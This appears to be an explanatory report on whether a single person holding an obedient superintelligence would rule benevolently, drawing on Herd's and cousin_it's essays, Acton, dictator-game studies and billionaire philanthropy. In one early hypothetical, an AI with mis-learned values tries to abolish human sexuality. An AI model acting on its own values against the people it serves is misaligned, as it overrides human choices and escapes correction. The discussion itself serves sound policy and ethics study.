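# Whether one person in control of a superintelligent AI would become a benevolent ruler

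## What does the claim say, and what situation does it assume?

Some writers on AI safety argue that most people would eventually rule well if they had complete and secure control of an obedient superintelligent AI. A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Seth Herd makes this argument at length in the online essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. Herd accepts that past rulers did great harm, but he thinks competition, greed and bad information caused most of it, and that an obedient superintelligence would remove those causes.

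The argument assumes that a superintelligence exists, that no other AI comes close to it, and that it takes instructions from one person, the *sole ruler*. The ruler has no remaining rivals, because the superintelligence could out-plan any army or government that wanted to resist. The question is what the ruler would do in this position. How someone might get into it, and whether anyone has a right to it, are separate questions.

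The scenario depends on the AI being *obedient*, which means that it reliably does what its controller intends, whatever the controller's values are. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), an optimistic essay about such systems, describes AIs that "follow the words and intent of our instructions" and report truthfully on what they do and observe. Following the intent is the difficult part. If the ruler ordered solar farms across California, an AI that followed only the words might clear the redwood forests to make room for them, while an obedient one would have to work out whether the ruler would mind. The scenario assumes that somebody has solved the problem of making an AI do this reliably.

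An AI that acted on its own values might refuse a ruler's order to starve a province, and might feed the province without anyone asking. An obedient AI would do either on request, equally well. Developers may still have reason to prefer obedience, because they could get an AI's values wrong. For example, an AI trained never to write erotica might, once superintelligent, conclude that human sexuality is wrong and try to abolish it. Whoever controls an obedient AI can tell it to stop, but the danger then lies in that person's values instead of the AI's.

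### What the ruler has, and what stays open

The ruler holds *secure power*, meaning power that no rival, subject, illness or old age can realistically take away. Nobody has ever had this, because every king and dictator so far has aged, and most have had to watch their generals. The ruler is also so rich that more money would be of no use. When a critic objected that powerful people would still hurt others for profit, Herd replied that profit no longer matters once one AI can outproduce everybody else. Machines do the farming, policing and fighting, so the ruler doesn't need anyone's labour and has no reason to force people to work, but has no practical reason to keep them content either. The ruler can get a true answer to almost any question by asking the AI.

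The ruler could learn how people are doing by asking the AI, but the assumptions do not guarantee that the ruler will be curious or willing to listen to an unwelcome answer. An AI that obeys will presumably soften its answers if the ruler orders it to. The assumptions also leave the ruler's character open, so the ruler could be a sadist, or a kind person who never thinks to ask how things are going on the other side of the world.

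A ruler who is safe from coups can still be held in contempt. One reader pointed out to Herd that plenty of people already live in near-complete physical safety and still worry a good deal about what others think of them, and Herd agreed that this would remain a real motive. Herd expects that the ruler will hear himself called a tyrant and a buffoon. How he would respond depends on the sort of person he is.

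### Three standards of benevolence

"Ruling well" could describe very different worlds, and Herd complains, fairly, that people on both sides seldom say which they mean. This report distinguishes three standards. Under *humane rule*, the lowest, people live safely and in comfort, and nobody persecutes them. *Good rule* also requires that people are free and that most of them would approve of the world they live in. A *near-best future* is far more demanding, because it must contain most of the value that the future could have contained.

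Suppose a ruler loves the small town she grew up in. She has the AI end hunger and disease, stop violent crime, and give every family a house with a garden. Then she makes her town's customs permanent everywhere, including its schooling, its religious festivals and its idea of a proper marriage. She sends no one to prison, but the AI refuses to help anyone build a different kind of life and lets no one settle beyond Earth. Her rule is humane, and very comfortable by the standards of most of history. It is not a near-best future, because people miss out on almost everything they might have become, built or discovered, and the rest of the universe stays empty. It probably fails as good rule too, because her subjects are not free, even if many of them are happy.

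The gap between good rule and a near-best future is harder for the ruler and her subjects to see. Suppose the same ruler relents and lets people live as they like, and nearly everyone approves of the result. Suppose also that the AI systems doing the world's work are sentient and suffer, but neither she nor her subjects have noticed, so a survey of the citizens would not reveal the problem. Herd lists this among the moral mistakes that a basically decent ruler could make and never correct.

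These standards do not exactly match Herd's own terms. He calls an outcome good if the people living in it and many thoughtful people alive today would highly approve of it, which is close to good rule. His "near-optimal" is looser than a near-best future. It allows a ruler to keep a large share of all resources for private projects, and Herd concedes in a footnote that such an outcome might be "a moral tragedy compared to best outcomes". So even if Herd is right, the outcome could fall short of the highest standard.

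### "Eventually" and "most"

Herd is trying to predict where things settle in the long run, and he allows that the early period could be rough. He jokes that a ruler called Sam might have everyone celebrate "Samday" each week for a decade or a millennium. He thinks Sam's starting values matter less than the decades or centuries of *reflection* that follow, meaning examining and revising one's own values in light of facts, arguments and experience.

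That makes the claim hard to test. A terrible first decade would not refute it, since a defender can always answer that the ruler needed more time, and no one has ever held power for three hundred years. Evidence about how people change over months or years in power bears on the question only indirectly.

Even if the ruler eventually becomes benevolent, people who die before then won't benefit, and a culture the ruler has erased may not come back. Worse, an early choice could cause *lock-in*, which means fixing values or institutions so firmly that they can't be corrected later. For example, the ruler might order the AI in the first year to protect one religion forever and ignore any later instruction to stop. Any wisdom the ruler gained over the next two centuries would then make no difference. Herd thinks people with secure power would rarely bind themselves like this, because they would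 be giving up their own freedom. His claim that the ruler would eventually become benevolent depends on this being true.

"Most people" is also ambiguous. It could refer to humanity at large or to the much smaller set of people who might plausibly end up in control of a superintelligence, and the two groups may differ in character. Herd makes his claim about most of those now in positions of power, while granting that they are somewhat worse than average. Even if most people would rule well, the one who gains control might not. If one person in ten would rule cruelly, the sole ruler could be that person, and nobody could outvote them the way nine decent members of a parliament can outvote a vicious one.

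### Where the question comes from

The usual reply to such optimism is that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". The historian Lord Acton wrote this in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), during a quarrel about how to write history. Mandell Creighton, a clergyman and historian, had written a work on the popes, and Acton reviewed it harshly for the journal Creighton edited. First Things' *Power and corruption* recounts that Creighton published the review but privately disputed the charge of whitewashing.

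In a rather fierce reply, Acton objected that Creighton's account made the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries sound tolerant and enlightened, when they had set up a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws. Creighton wanted historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton thought historians should presume wrongdoing, and more strongly the more power a ruler had, because no court had been able to hold such people to account and historians had to make up for that.

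So the maxim is largely a rule about the burden of proof. Acton did believe that authority corrupts people, but his letter doesn't explain how, and the rulers he names had enemies. He accuses Elizabeth I of asking a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart and William III of ordering the destruction of a Scottish clan, and neither had anything like secure power. Herd could accept all of Acton's examples and still deny that the maxim applies to a ruler with nothing to fear.

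Another sentence in the same letter is a bigger problem for Herd: "There is no worse heresy than that the office sanctifies the holder of it." Herd's claim that secure power probably "purifies" sounds very like this heresy. He means that a person who lives without fear and with good advice tends to improve, not that a ruler's acts become right because a ruler performs them. But if Acton is right about who bears the burden of proof, Herd bears it.

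The modern form of the question goes back to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating the future of AI on a shared blog. Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of trying to take over the world. Yudkowsky, who had his own evolutionary explanation of why power corrupts, replied in "Not Taking Over the World", a piece included in their collected exchanges. He posed the challenge of saying what you would do with unlimited power, if someone handed it to you, so as not to take over the world.

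Yudkowsky argued that doing nothing would still be a choice to leave people sick and poor, and that if you passed the decision to other people, you would share responsibility for whatever they chose. His most useful point is that unlimited power removes the excuse of necessity. Rulers have always been able to say that they had to crush their enemies, or spy on their subjects to prevent a revolt. A ruler with unlimited power doesn't have to do any of this, and one who does it anyway is a tyrant who enjoys it. Yudkowsky even set aside the known laws of physics, because he wanted to find out what a person's morality contains once circumstances no longer force anything. He didn't predict how people would in fact behave, but Herd's essay does.

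Hanson answered that he would make no sudden moves and would think very carefully first. A reader objected that about a hundred people die every minute, or roughly a million for each week he spent thinking. Another expected trouble whatever the ruler did, because giving each individual what he or she wants would dissolve the traditional and collective ways of life that some people value most, while everyone who wanted a different utopia would hate a single imposed one. This is a problem for good rule in particular, because good rule needs the approval of most people, though not all.

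The 2026 debate began in comment threads, where Herd and a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, kept disagreeing and decided to write a joint post. Each wrote a statement in private, sent it to the other, and revised it to answer the other's points. After about ten rounds over a month, they published, still in disagreement. By then Herd's side no longer fit the format, and it became the separate essay. cousin_it holds that a future under one or a few people with obedient AI would probably be terrible, since subjects have usually fared worse under more absolute and less accountable power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* gives a related reason for worry: people behave decently partly because they live among and depend on others of roughly equal power, and a fair number might do terrible things without that restraint.

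Neither debater wants a sole ruler. cousin_it would rather that nobody built powerful AI, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders. Herd thinks it is safer to wait until people have better plans, and he defends the single ruler as a lesser evil. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he had already laid out his fear that if many people controlled AIs able to invent new weapons, whoever struck first would win. This comparison is separate from the claim about benevolence, because one ruler could be less dangerous than many armed rivals and still be a bad ruler.

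### Why people ask it now

In 2008 unlimited power was a thought experiment in ethics, but it looks less remote today. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI has released new mathematical results, each with a certificate that a computer can check. When a declaration called on the company to affirm human authorship, it declined, saying that an AI system had generated the proof entirely and that claiming a human author would misrepresent this. Until recently only people produced new proofs, though a superintelligence would have to surpass people in nearly every field, not only mathematics.

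A small number of people already control the strongest AI systems, because only a few companies build them and decide who may use them and on what terms. Governments want a say too. For example, cousin_it pointed to the US government's demand that the AI of Anthropic, one of these companies, place no restrictions on the government. Power in the wider world is still much more spread out. In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar (2025) notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as one per cent. She warns that advanced AI could concentrate power far more than anything has so far.

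## Why might secure power make a ruler kinder?

Herd thinks people behave worst when they are frightened or fighting for something, and nearly every ruler in history has been both. A sole ruler with secure power would be neither. His argument in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* comes down to six premises, although he doesn't number them himself:

1. Most people wish others more good than ill.
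2. Threat and competition bring out the worst in them.
3. Secure power removes both, because the ruler has no rivals and nothing to lose.
4. Character follows circumstances over time. People who live in better conditions first act better and eventually become better.
5. An honest adviser removes ignorance, because the ruler can ask the AI what a policy will do before ordering it.
6. Centuries leave room for change, so a grudge or a bad idea has a long time to wear off.

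The first premise is easy to satisfy. A man who gives nothing to charity satisfies it if he feels sorry for an injured stranger and has no wish to hurt anyone. Herd calls such people "basically good" and thinks they are the vast majority, including most people whom doctors would class as psychopaths. He argues from everyday experience that some people abuse children and pets but most look after them, and he thinks powerful people usually do too.

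Of the three standards of benevolence, humane rule needs the fewest premises. If the ruler wishes people slightly more good than ill, and looking after them takes one instruction to the AI, people will probably be safe and well fed even if the ruler never improves as a person. Herd fell back on this argument when a commenter doubted that rulers would care about moral consistency. He answered that he didn't expect anyone to change their values, and that the ruler would only have to tell the AI to make life better for people. This claim is much weaker than the essay's, in which change over time is central. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* also emphasizes abundance, and suggests that most people might end up all right even under an extreme dictator.

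Good rule takes more than feeding people, because a ruler who feeds everyone might still ban their religion or choose whom they marry. Herd's argument also requires the ruler to feel safe enough to tolerate dissent and to know what people actually want. He expects basically good rulers to allow free speech and thought, since controlling what people think "seems pretty obviously evil".

The argument for a near-best future depends on all six premises. Hardly anyone alive today is likely to hold the best possible values, so the ruler's values would have to change a great deal, in the right direction, without getting locked in along the way. Herd thinks free subjects would help, because their moral progress would reach the ruler through the AI. He also predicts that most people, on reflection, would come to care about everyone's freedom and welfare, which is more doubtful.

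If power does not improve character, Herd can still argue for humane rule, but he loses part of his case for good rule and all of his case for a near-best future. If most people do not wish others well, he loses his case for all three.

### How confident is Herd?

Herd gives a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person gains control of a superintelligence and keeps it for as long as they like. He gives a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a very bad outcome, in which that person is extremely sadistic or almost entirely lacks empathy. The second estimate is for the people most likely to gain control; he thinks fewer than one person in a hundred among humanity at large is plainly sadistic toward most others, but believes such people are more common in positions of power.

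Both figures apply to the long run, and only if the AI obeys. "Good" is also a broad category here. Herd's example of a fairly good future is one locked into traditional values with everyone happy. The ruler who made her home town's customs permanent everywhere might count as fairly good by that standard, even though her subjects are not free. Herd gives no figure for the best outcomes, which he calls near-optimal, and says only that there is "a substantial chance" of them.

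The two ranges also leave almost no room for outcomes that are mediocre and permanent, since they add up to 100 at both ends (99 and 1, 90 and 10). Herd thinks such outcomes are unlikely because he can't picture someone choosing a universe of suburbs, or an Earth frozen in place with nothing beyond it, and never changing their mind. He admits that this is "an awfully weak means of reasoning". A commenter compared his reasoning to that of a Christian who can't imagine anyone living forever without once trying to worship God. The comparison seems fair, since a ruler who likes quiet suburbs may go on liking them.

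Herd bases these numbers on personal judgement rather than data. He writes that his guesses are as unreliable as the intuitions he criticises, and that he has spent limited time on the subject. He calls putting the future in one person's hands "a risky proposition", and by his own estimates the chance of a horrific outcome could be as high as one in ten. He would rather see AI development slow down or pause. He thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, because an exceptionally bad member would not have full control.

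### Competing for power and holding it

Herd blames much of what past rulers did on competition for power rather than on power itself. A prince who inherited a throne often had brothers who wanted it, and if he lost it they might kill him and his children. More power nearly always brought more dangerous competition. Herd thinks this competition favours ruthless people and also makes decent people worse. He expects power held without competition to do the opposite, which is why he says it "purifies".

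Herd's earlier essay, *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, put more weight on the competition for power. He wrote that the people who want power most and fight for it most viciously tend to get it, and that advanced AI would tempt some of the worst of them by making a coup more rewarding. He already suspected that a dictator would eventually share the wealth unless the dictator was both strongly sociopathic and sadistic, but added, "But I'd hate to gamble on this". The 2026 essay is more hopeful because he now expects that holding power safely would undo much of the damage done in winning it.

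The sole ruler will probably have won a contest for power first, perhaps the fiercest there has ever been. Herd expects the later improvement in the ruler's character to outweigh any damage from this contest in most cases. But if circumstances shape character as strongly as he believes, years of fighting will have shaped it too, and the ruler will give the AI its first orders just as the fighting ends. Someone who has spent twenty years treating critics as enemies may decide what to do about them in the first week.

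No ruler has ever held secure power, so Herd argues that we have to predict its effects from psychology, though he calls his psychological evidence indirect. One critic replied that this sounds like "the real dictatorship has never been tried". That is a little unfair, because Herd names a specific difference with testable consequences. If fear of losing power made rulers behave badly, those with less to fear should have treated their subjects better, and people whose power is safe should behave better in experiments than people whose power is under threat.

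"Purifies" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Herd means that a ruler with plenty of time to think will make their beliefs and values more coherent. A ruler who is kind to nearly everyone but punishes criminals' families along with the criminals might notice one day that she pities the children, and stop. But a ruler who enjoys cruelty and only occasionally feels pity also has conflicting values, and he could resolve the conflict by getting rid of the pity. Herd says that purifying is very bad when a person's values are bad on balance, and that no amount of safety, joy or information will improve some people.

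Herd claims that the ruler's starting values matter less than the centuries of reflection that follow. Reflection might change almost every particular opinion a ruler holds. But if it only makes values more coherent, the outcome still depends on whether the ruler was kind or cruel on balance at the start. For people with mixed motives, Herd relies instead on the hope that an easy and happy life will tip them toward kindness.

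Some people may have no single balance between kindness and cruelty. One commenter objected that people can feel great empathy for their own group and be sadistic toward outsiders, so what matters is whom they count as their own. A ruler who loves his nation and hates its neighbours could make his values coherent by deciding that the neighbours deserve to suffer. His sympathies might widen through long conversations with an honest AI, or shrink if he gets used to treating people as playthings.

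Comfort may not improve people. Herd thinks happy people almost never abuse those in their power, and that the ruler could ask the AI how to become happy. He describes hearing criticism from a position of safety, with honest advisers, as "roughly the recipe by which people grow". But another commenter argued that moral progress tends to come from hard work and unpleasant feelings, which people seldom seek out. He asked readers to imagine a three-year-old who gets whatever she asks an AI for and never faces a difficulty unless she requests one. She probably wouldn't grow into a very good adult. The comparison is exaggerated, because an adult ruler already has a formed character, but he too could go for centuries without having to apologise to anyone.

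### Would a safe ruler still want admiration?

One reader reminded Herd that safe people still care what others think of them. The reader concluded that a dictator might therefore reshape the culture so that everyone keeps thinking highly of him.

Herd thinks that worry about one's standing is much milder than the fear that a successful rebel will torture you and your family. He also thinks the wish for approval might do some good. The simplest way for such a powerful ruler to become popular is to give people what they want, and the AI will know that hurting people doesn't improve their morale. The ruler could order the AI to make everyone adore him, but Herd thinks forced admiration loses much of its appeal. Taking over people's minds for applause also seems to Herd so clearly evil that only someone with an unusual view of himself would do it.

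That may be true of mind control, but a ruler has milder methods. He can commission flattering schoolbooks, name holidays after himself, and have the AI quietly hide the rudest jokes about him. People would still feel that their opinions were their own, and he could enjoy their praise without thinking much about how he got it. Herd himself expects even good rulers may shape the culture.

Herd also says that forced admiration need not be very harmful in itself. By the standard of good rule it is harmful, because people whose opinions the AI has fixed are not free. Their approval would also be worthless as evidence, since they would approve of anything. Herd's own definition of a good outcome offers some protection, because it also depends on what thoughtful people alive today would think of that world.

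A bigger problem is that status stays scarce even when the AI can give everyone food and a house, because only one person can be the most admired in the world. Suppose a singer becomes better loved than the ruler. No amount of wealth will change that, but the ruler could order the AI to make her songs, or her, disappear. Herd's own list of risks includes a ruler who intervenes against individuals or cultural movements because the harm seems small in an otherwise wonderful world. He also concedes that being horrible does win some status games with some crowds.

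Some people also enjoy dominating others for its own sake. One commenter pointed out that powerful people will have a small urge to dominate as well as a small urge to be charitable. Herd's definition of "basically good" does not exclude this, because he treats the desire for dominance as largely separate from goodwill. A ruler could wish his subjects well, make them all rich, and still enjoy their submission.

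Secure power doesn't remove sexual desire. When a reader brought up mating instincts, Herd answered that a ruler who wasn't highly sadistic would rather have partners who liked and respected him. Many people would, but his own example of the Russian nobility is a reason not to rely on that preference. He believes the nobles were rarely sadistic toward their serfs but probably exploited them sexually fairly often.

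The third premise is therefore only partly true. Secure power would end a ruler's fear of violent overthrow, which may have driven some of the worst things rulers have done. But he would still have his other wants, and nobody could stop him from acting on them.

### cousin_it's opposing case

cousin_it accepts that an AI-assisted overlord would be historically new, but "not 100% new", because there have been very large differences in power before. His main example is Leopold II, who was king of the Belgians and also ruled the Congo. Leopold was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Since he was the same man in both places, cousin_it concludes that the treatment depended mostly on how much more powerful he was than the people he ruled.

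The comparison is useful because it holds the ruler's character fixed, but power was not the only thing that differed. Herd points out that Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, while a sole ruler wouldn't need rubber from anyone. Even so, the case shows that a man can treat one population decently and another monstrously for years, which makes it hard to predict a ruler's conduct from how kind he is on the whole.

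cousin_it expects the reply about rubber, so he turns to the Native Americans, whose labour the early United States didn't need. Herd answers that the settlers wanted their land. cousin_it then imagines an overlord so rich that he can easily spare land and resources for his favourite creatures, and asks why we, with all our imperfections, would be the favourites. The overlord could have the AI create new creatures that he liked better, or he could keep some of us and discard the rest. This is a harder objection to answer, because the overlord in it is neither greedy nor afraid. Herd has to rely on ordinary goodwill toward the people who already exist.

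A ruler who sincerely believes he is helping could still do great harm. cousin_it suggests that such a ruler might put gay people through conversion therapy, or try to create a "New Soviet Man", the ideal citizen of Soviet ideology. Herd expects an honest AI to talk the ruler out of such plans eventually, but cousin_it thinks rulers want yes-men and will insist on a yes-man AI. cousin_it expects a ruler with that kind of adviser to gradually become self-important and see other people as less real.

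cousin_it argues that if several overlords compete, the winners will be those who waste the least on ordinary people. Herd largely agrees, which is one reason he thinks a single ruler would be less dangerous. cousin_it accepts that one powerful and benevolent agent might be able to provide plenty for everyone, but he sees no reason to expect a single ruler to be benevolent.

He argues that if people were good enough by nature, there would not be so much easily preventable homelessness today, and he takes history as an upper limit on how good we can assume people to be. Herd replies that the world he has in mind would be so wealthy that even the small share a ruler left for everyone else would be enormous. Homelessness does show that safe, comfortable people often leave others without help. But ending it today costs taxpayers money and requires a great many people to agree on how to do it,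 while a sole ruler could end it with a single sentence to the AI.

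## Is weak goodwill enough when generosity costs almost nothing?

Herd's fallback argument for humane rule assumes only that the ruler cares a little about other people and is so rich that she wouldn't notice the cost of looking after them. Whether the argument holds depends less on how much she cares than on what else she wants.

Some of her wants will be *satiable preferences*, where each further unit of resources she spends adds less value than the last. A second house adds less than the first, and a four-hundredth adds very little. With *linear preferences*, value grows in proportion to the resources she spends, without limit. Someone who wants as many copies of herself as possible, for example, could always use another galaxy to make more.

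### An illustration

The numbers here are invented, and only show how the argument works. Suppose the ruler controls R units of resources, where one unit is as much as the whole world now produces in a year. She keeps x units and gives R - x to everyone else, and she values the outcome at

ln(x) + m(R - x).

The natural logarithm, ln(x), represents her satiable wants, where x is the share she keeps. It rises by the same amount each time x doubles, so each extra unit matters less to her than the one before. Her goodwill, m, is the value she places on one unit in other people's hands. The next unit is worth 1/x to her if she keeps it and m if she gives it away, so she does best where the two are equal, at x = 1/m.

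Now let R be ten billion (10^10) and m be one millionth (10^-6). She keeps a million units, which is 0.01 per cent of the total, and gives away the rest. If that were divided equally among the roughly eight billion people alive today, each would get more than the world's entire current output. She would not keep more if she got richer, because the amount she keeps, 1/m, does not depend on R. She would keep everything only if m were one ten-billionth or less.

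A much stingier ruler could still make everyone rich. If she gave away 1 per cent, ln(x) would fall from about 23.03 to 23.02, and people would receive a hundred million times what the world now produces. She might also want people to be comfortable but not care whether they got any richer. Modelling this by replacing m(R - x) with m ln(R - x) cuts her gift to about 10,000 units, which is a millionth of what she has but still ten thousand times today's output.

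If her selfish wants are linear, she values the outcome at x + m(R - x). Each unit she keeps is worth 1 and each unit she gives away is worth m, so she keeps everything whenever m is below 1. She would give other people nothing even if she cared about their share 90 per cent as much as her own, whereas the ruler with satiable wants gives away nearly everything when m is one millionth.

Most people probably have wants of both sorts, which is a problem for the argument. The satiable wants take very little to satisfy, and everything left goes to the strongest linear want. Suppose the ruler would like to fill space with monuments to her family, and values a unit spent on them at two millionths. She keeps half a million units to live on and spends the rest on monuments, because her goodwill makes a unit spent on others worth only one millionth to her. Her subjects would still be all right if she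 also had a satiable concern for them that was strong enough to take priority over the monuments. Such concern for people who already exist seems fairly natural.

If her ill will outweighs her goodwill, m is negative and the argument reverses. She keeps everything, even what she has no use for, because she prefers other people to have less. She could also use resources to hurt them. If she valued cruelty at one millionth per unit, she would keep the same million units as before and use the other 99.99 per cent to make people suffer. Abundance gives even a faint preference large effects, whether kind or cruel, so the outcome depends heavily on how common it is for likely rulers to have more ill will than goodwill.

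### What people give to someone who has no say

In a *dictator game*, a small-scale version of the ruler's choice, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of many such experiments. Dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average, and 36 per cent of them gave nothing, according to the summary in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019).

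Ten dollars is too little to change how much a student values the next dollar, so the linear formula should apply. Under that formula, anyone who cares even slightly less about a stranger than about himself would keep all the money. Most people give some away, which at face value suggests that they value a stranger's welfare at far more than one millionth of their own.

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) gives a good reason not to take the giving at face value. List paired University of Maryland undergraduates, gave each student $5, and gave the dictator in each pair another $5. In the ordinary version, dictators could pass on any part of the extra $5. In other versions they could also take $1, or up to $5, of the other player's money. In the last version, both players first earned their money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity's fund-raiser.

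| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| May take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| May take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| May take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

When players in the dictator role could take up to $5 of the other player's unearned money, at least half of them took $4.50 or more. List suggests that the available choices affect what people regard as acceptable. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the worst option, so people hand over a dollar or two, but it looks fairly decent when they could have taken all the other player's money. A sole ruler could do almost anything to her subjects, so she might feel virtuous for merely leaving them alone.

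The finding seems solid. Bardsley had earlier let dictators give up to seven units or take up to two, with similar results, and *Dictator giving and taking* (Drouvelis, 2023) found that average giving also fell among 165 dictators in Botswana. Engel had reported no significant effect from the option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked his analysis and found that the option clearly reduces giving, though the rest of his results held up.

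People are more restrained about money that belongs to someone else. In the version with earned money, two thirds of List's dictators neither gave nor took. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) pooled 39 experiments in which dictators take money from the other player instead of giving it. These dictators left the other player 35.5 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent in the usual game. A ruler might leave people's homes and savings alone for a similar reason. This restraint would do less to spread the new wealth, because machines would produce it and her subjects would not have earned it.

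Who receives the money also matters. *On the interpretation of giving in dictator games when the recipient is a charity* repeated the comparison with a charity in place of the stranger. The option to take money made almost no difference, and the most common choice was to give the charity everything. A ruler who sees her subjects as people in need may be much more generous than one who sees them as anonymous strangers.

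These games are a poor test of *weak* goodwill, though. A student who keeps all ten dollars shows only that his m is below 1. It could be a half or a millionth, or he might dislike the other player. If m is a millionth and his selfish wants can be fully satisfied, he would give away 99.99 per cent of his resources as sole ruler. So the selfish choices in List's experiment do little to weaken Herd's argument, which doesn't require people to be generous enough to share the ten dollars.

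The games also leave out most of what is frightening about a ruler. The dictator can take a few dollars, but he cannot give orders, humiliate anyone or lock anyone up. He makes only one choice, about a stranger. The experiment doesn't test whether he would enjoy being obeyed, or how he would treat the same people after thirty years of their complaints.

### Larger sums

In the illustration with satiable wants, a person keeps a fixed amount and gives away the rest, so the *share* she gives should rise as she gets richer. Experiments can check this at least roughly, and over the sums that experimenters can afford, the share seems to fall a little.

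Larney and colleagues pooled 18 estimates of how raising the stakes affects giving in dictator games. People gave a slightly smaller share of larger sums, and the drop grew with the gap between the small and large stakes. They estimated that raising the stakes a hundredfold would have a medium-sized effect. But the high stake in the median study was only $20. A few studies used much larger sums, including one in Bangladesh that offered a hundred days' pay, but none offered enough to change how someone lives.

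*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* describes an experiment in which people decided in advance how much of a lottery prize they would give to charity. The prizes were €5, €100 and €1,000, and the largest was about a month's pay for people of their age. The share they pledged fell as the prize rose, though they still pledged roughly 20 per cent of the €1,000. About the same number of people pledged half at each prize level. Pledging the whole prize was common when the prize was small, but nobody did so when it was large.

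*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* reports a more hopeful result. Two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each, with almost no conditions. On average, the recipients spent over $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in gifts to charity. The researchers asked half of the recipients to share their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. The two groups were about equally generous, so a wish to look good probably doesn't explain the result. But most of the money that benefited others did not go to charity, and presumably much of it went to family and friends. That makes the study weaker evidence of how a ruler would treat eight billion strangers.

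People also judge an amount by comparing it with the amounts around it. In the final round of the television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot, which averaged over $20,000. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) found that contestants cooperated surprisingly often over sums that would normally matter to them but looked tiny by the show's standards. The paper calls such sums "big peanuts". The cost of ending world hunger might look similarly small to someone deciding what to do with a galaxy. This is about the best laboratory support the argument has, but it is indirect, since splitting a jackpot with a fellow contestant isn't the same as giving to someone who can do nothing in return.

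### What billionaires give

Billionaires are the closest thing we have to people who can already buy everything they want for themselves. Forbes reported in September 2026 that the 400 richest Americans had donated just 4 per cent of their wealth to charity. Mark (2026), in *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire*, cites the report and adds that their fortunes had grown by $1.4 trillion, or 21 per cent, in twelve months. On those figures, they gained about four times as much in one year as they had ever given away.

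That is hard to reconcile with the illustration. A person with fifty billion dollars can hardly spend the last forty on himself, so satiable wants and a little goodwill should have led him to give most of it away. Some billionaires may be waiting to give more, since the 4 per cent counts only past giving. Much of their wealth is in shares that give them control of a company, and giving money away well takes effort and staff. Herd could fairly reply that a sole ruler would lose no control by being generous, and that the AI would do the work. But some billionaires may have wants that no amount of money would satisfy, such as for a higher place on the list or a bigger rocket, and a ruler could have such wants too.

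Billionaires differ greatly in how much they give away. Lake (2026), in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*, estimates that the investor George Soros has given away 76 per cent of his fortune, a larger share than the people who signed the pledge, a public promise to give away at least half. The writer MacKenzie Scott had given $26 billion by August 2026, and Lake (2026), in *Most billionaires are stuck in 'slow philanthropy'*, treats her as an exception among billionaires whose fortunes grow faster than they can give them away. Scott made about a third of the $19.2 billion in very large American gifts in 2025, according to Lake (2026), in *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*. An average that depends so heavily on one or two people is a bad guide to what a single ruler would do, because the ruler is much more likely to resemble the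 typical billionaire than Scott.

Even so, a ruler as generous as the typical billionaire might give enough. Four per cent of the ruler's ten billion units is 400 million times the world's present output, and people would live extremely well on it. The main danger to their comfort is a ruler who gives nothing or wants them to suffer. Figures on billionaires' donations are little help in estimating how likely such a ruler is.

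### Why comfort for everyone may still waste most of the future

A ruler could spend 4 per cent of their resources on making everyone rich and waste the other 96. The waste would hardly matter for humane rule, but it would prevent a near-best future. *The value of moral diversity*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, presents a simple model of this problem. Its author credits the idea to the philosopher Will MacAskill.

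The model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist term for those devoted to helping others, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" want the same resources for other goals, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves, and they value each additional resource as much as the last. "Easygoers" can be satisfied with limited resources. They might want a pleasant utopia for humans across the Milky Way and not care much what happens beyond it.

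Suppose the powerholders auction off all the resources in space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, while distant galaxies stay cheap and are divided among bodhisattvas and rivals. Nearly all the resources are in those distant galaxies, so the fraction of possible value achieved is roughly the bodhisattvas' share of them. With three bodhisattvas and one rival, that would be about three quarters.

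Forethought gives an example in which one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With N powerholders chosen at random, the chance that at least one is of either type is 1 - (1 - 0.0002)^N. The two types are equally common, so the bodhisattvas can expect half of the value in those cases. The expected share of achievable value is therefore about 0.01 per cent with one random ruler, 9 per cent with a thousand powerholders and 43 per cent with ten thousand, and it approaches 50 per cent as N grows further.

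The 0.01 per cent figure is compatible with a happy life under the ruler. She would almost certainly be an easygoer, and her subjects might live in a utopia that most of them loved. The model gives that world a score close to zero because nobody uses the distant galaxies for anything valuable, but her rule could still pass as good.

The figure also depends entirely on the guess about bodhisattvas. With a single ruler, the expected value is just the chance that she is a bodhisattva. Forethought estimates that chance by multiplying three guesses: 0.1 to 50 per cent for a strong enough commitment to doing good, 10 to 50 per cent for reflecting in the right way, and 1 to 100 per cent for starting from the right intuitions. The result ranges from one in a million to one in four. At the top of that range, a random ruler would achieve a quarter of all possible value in expectation.

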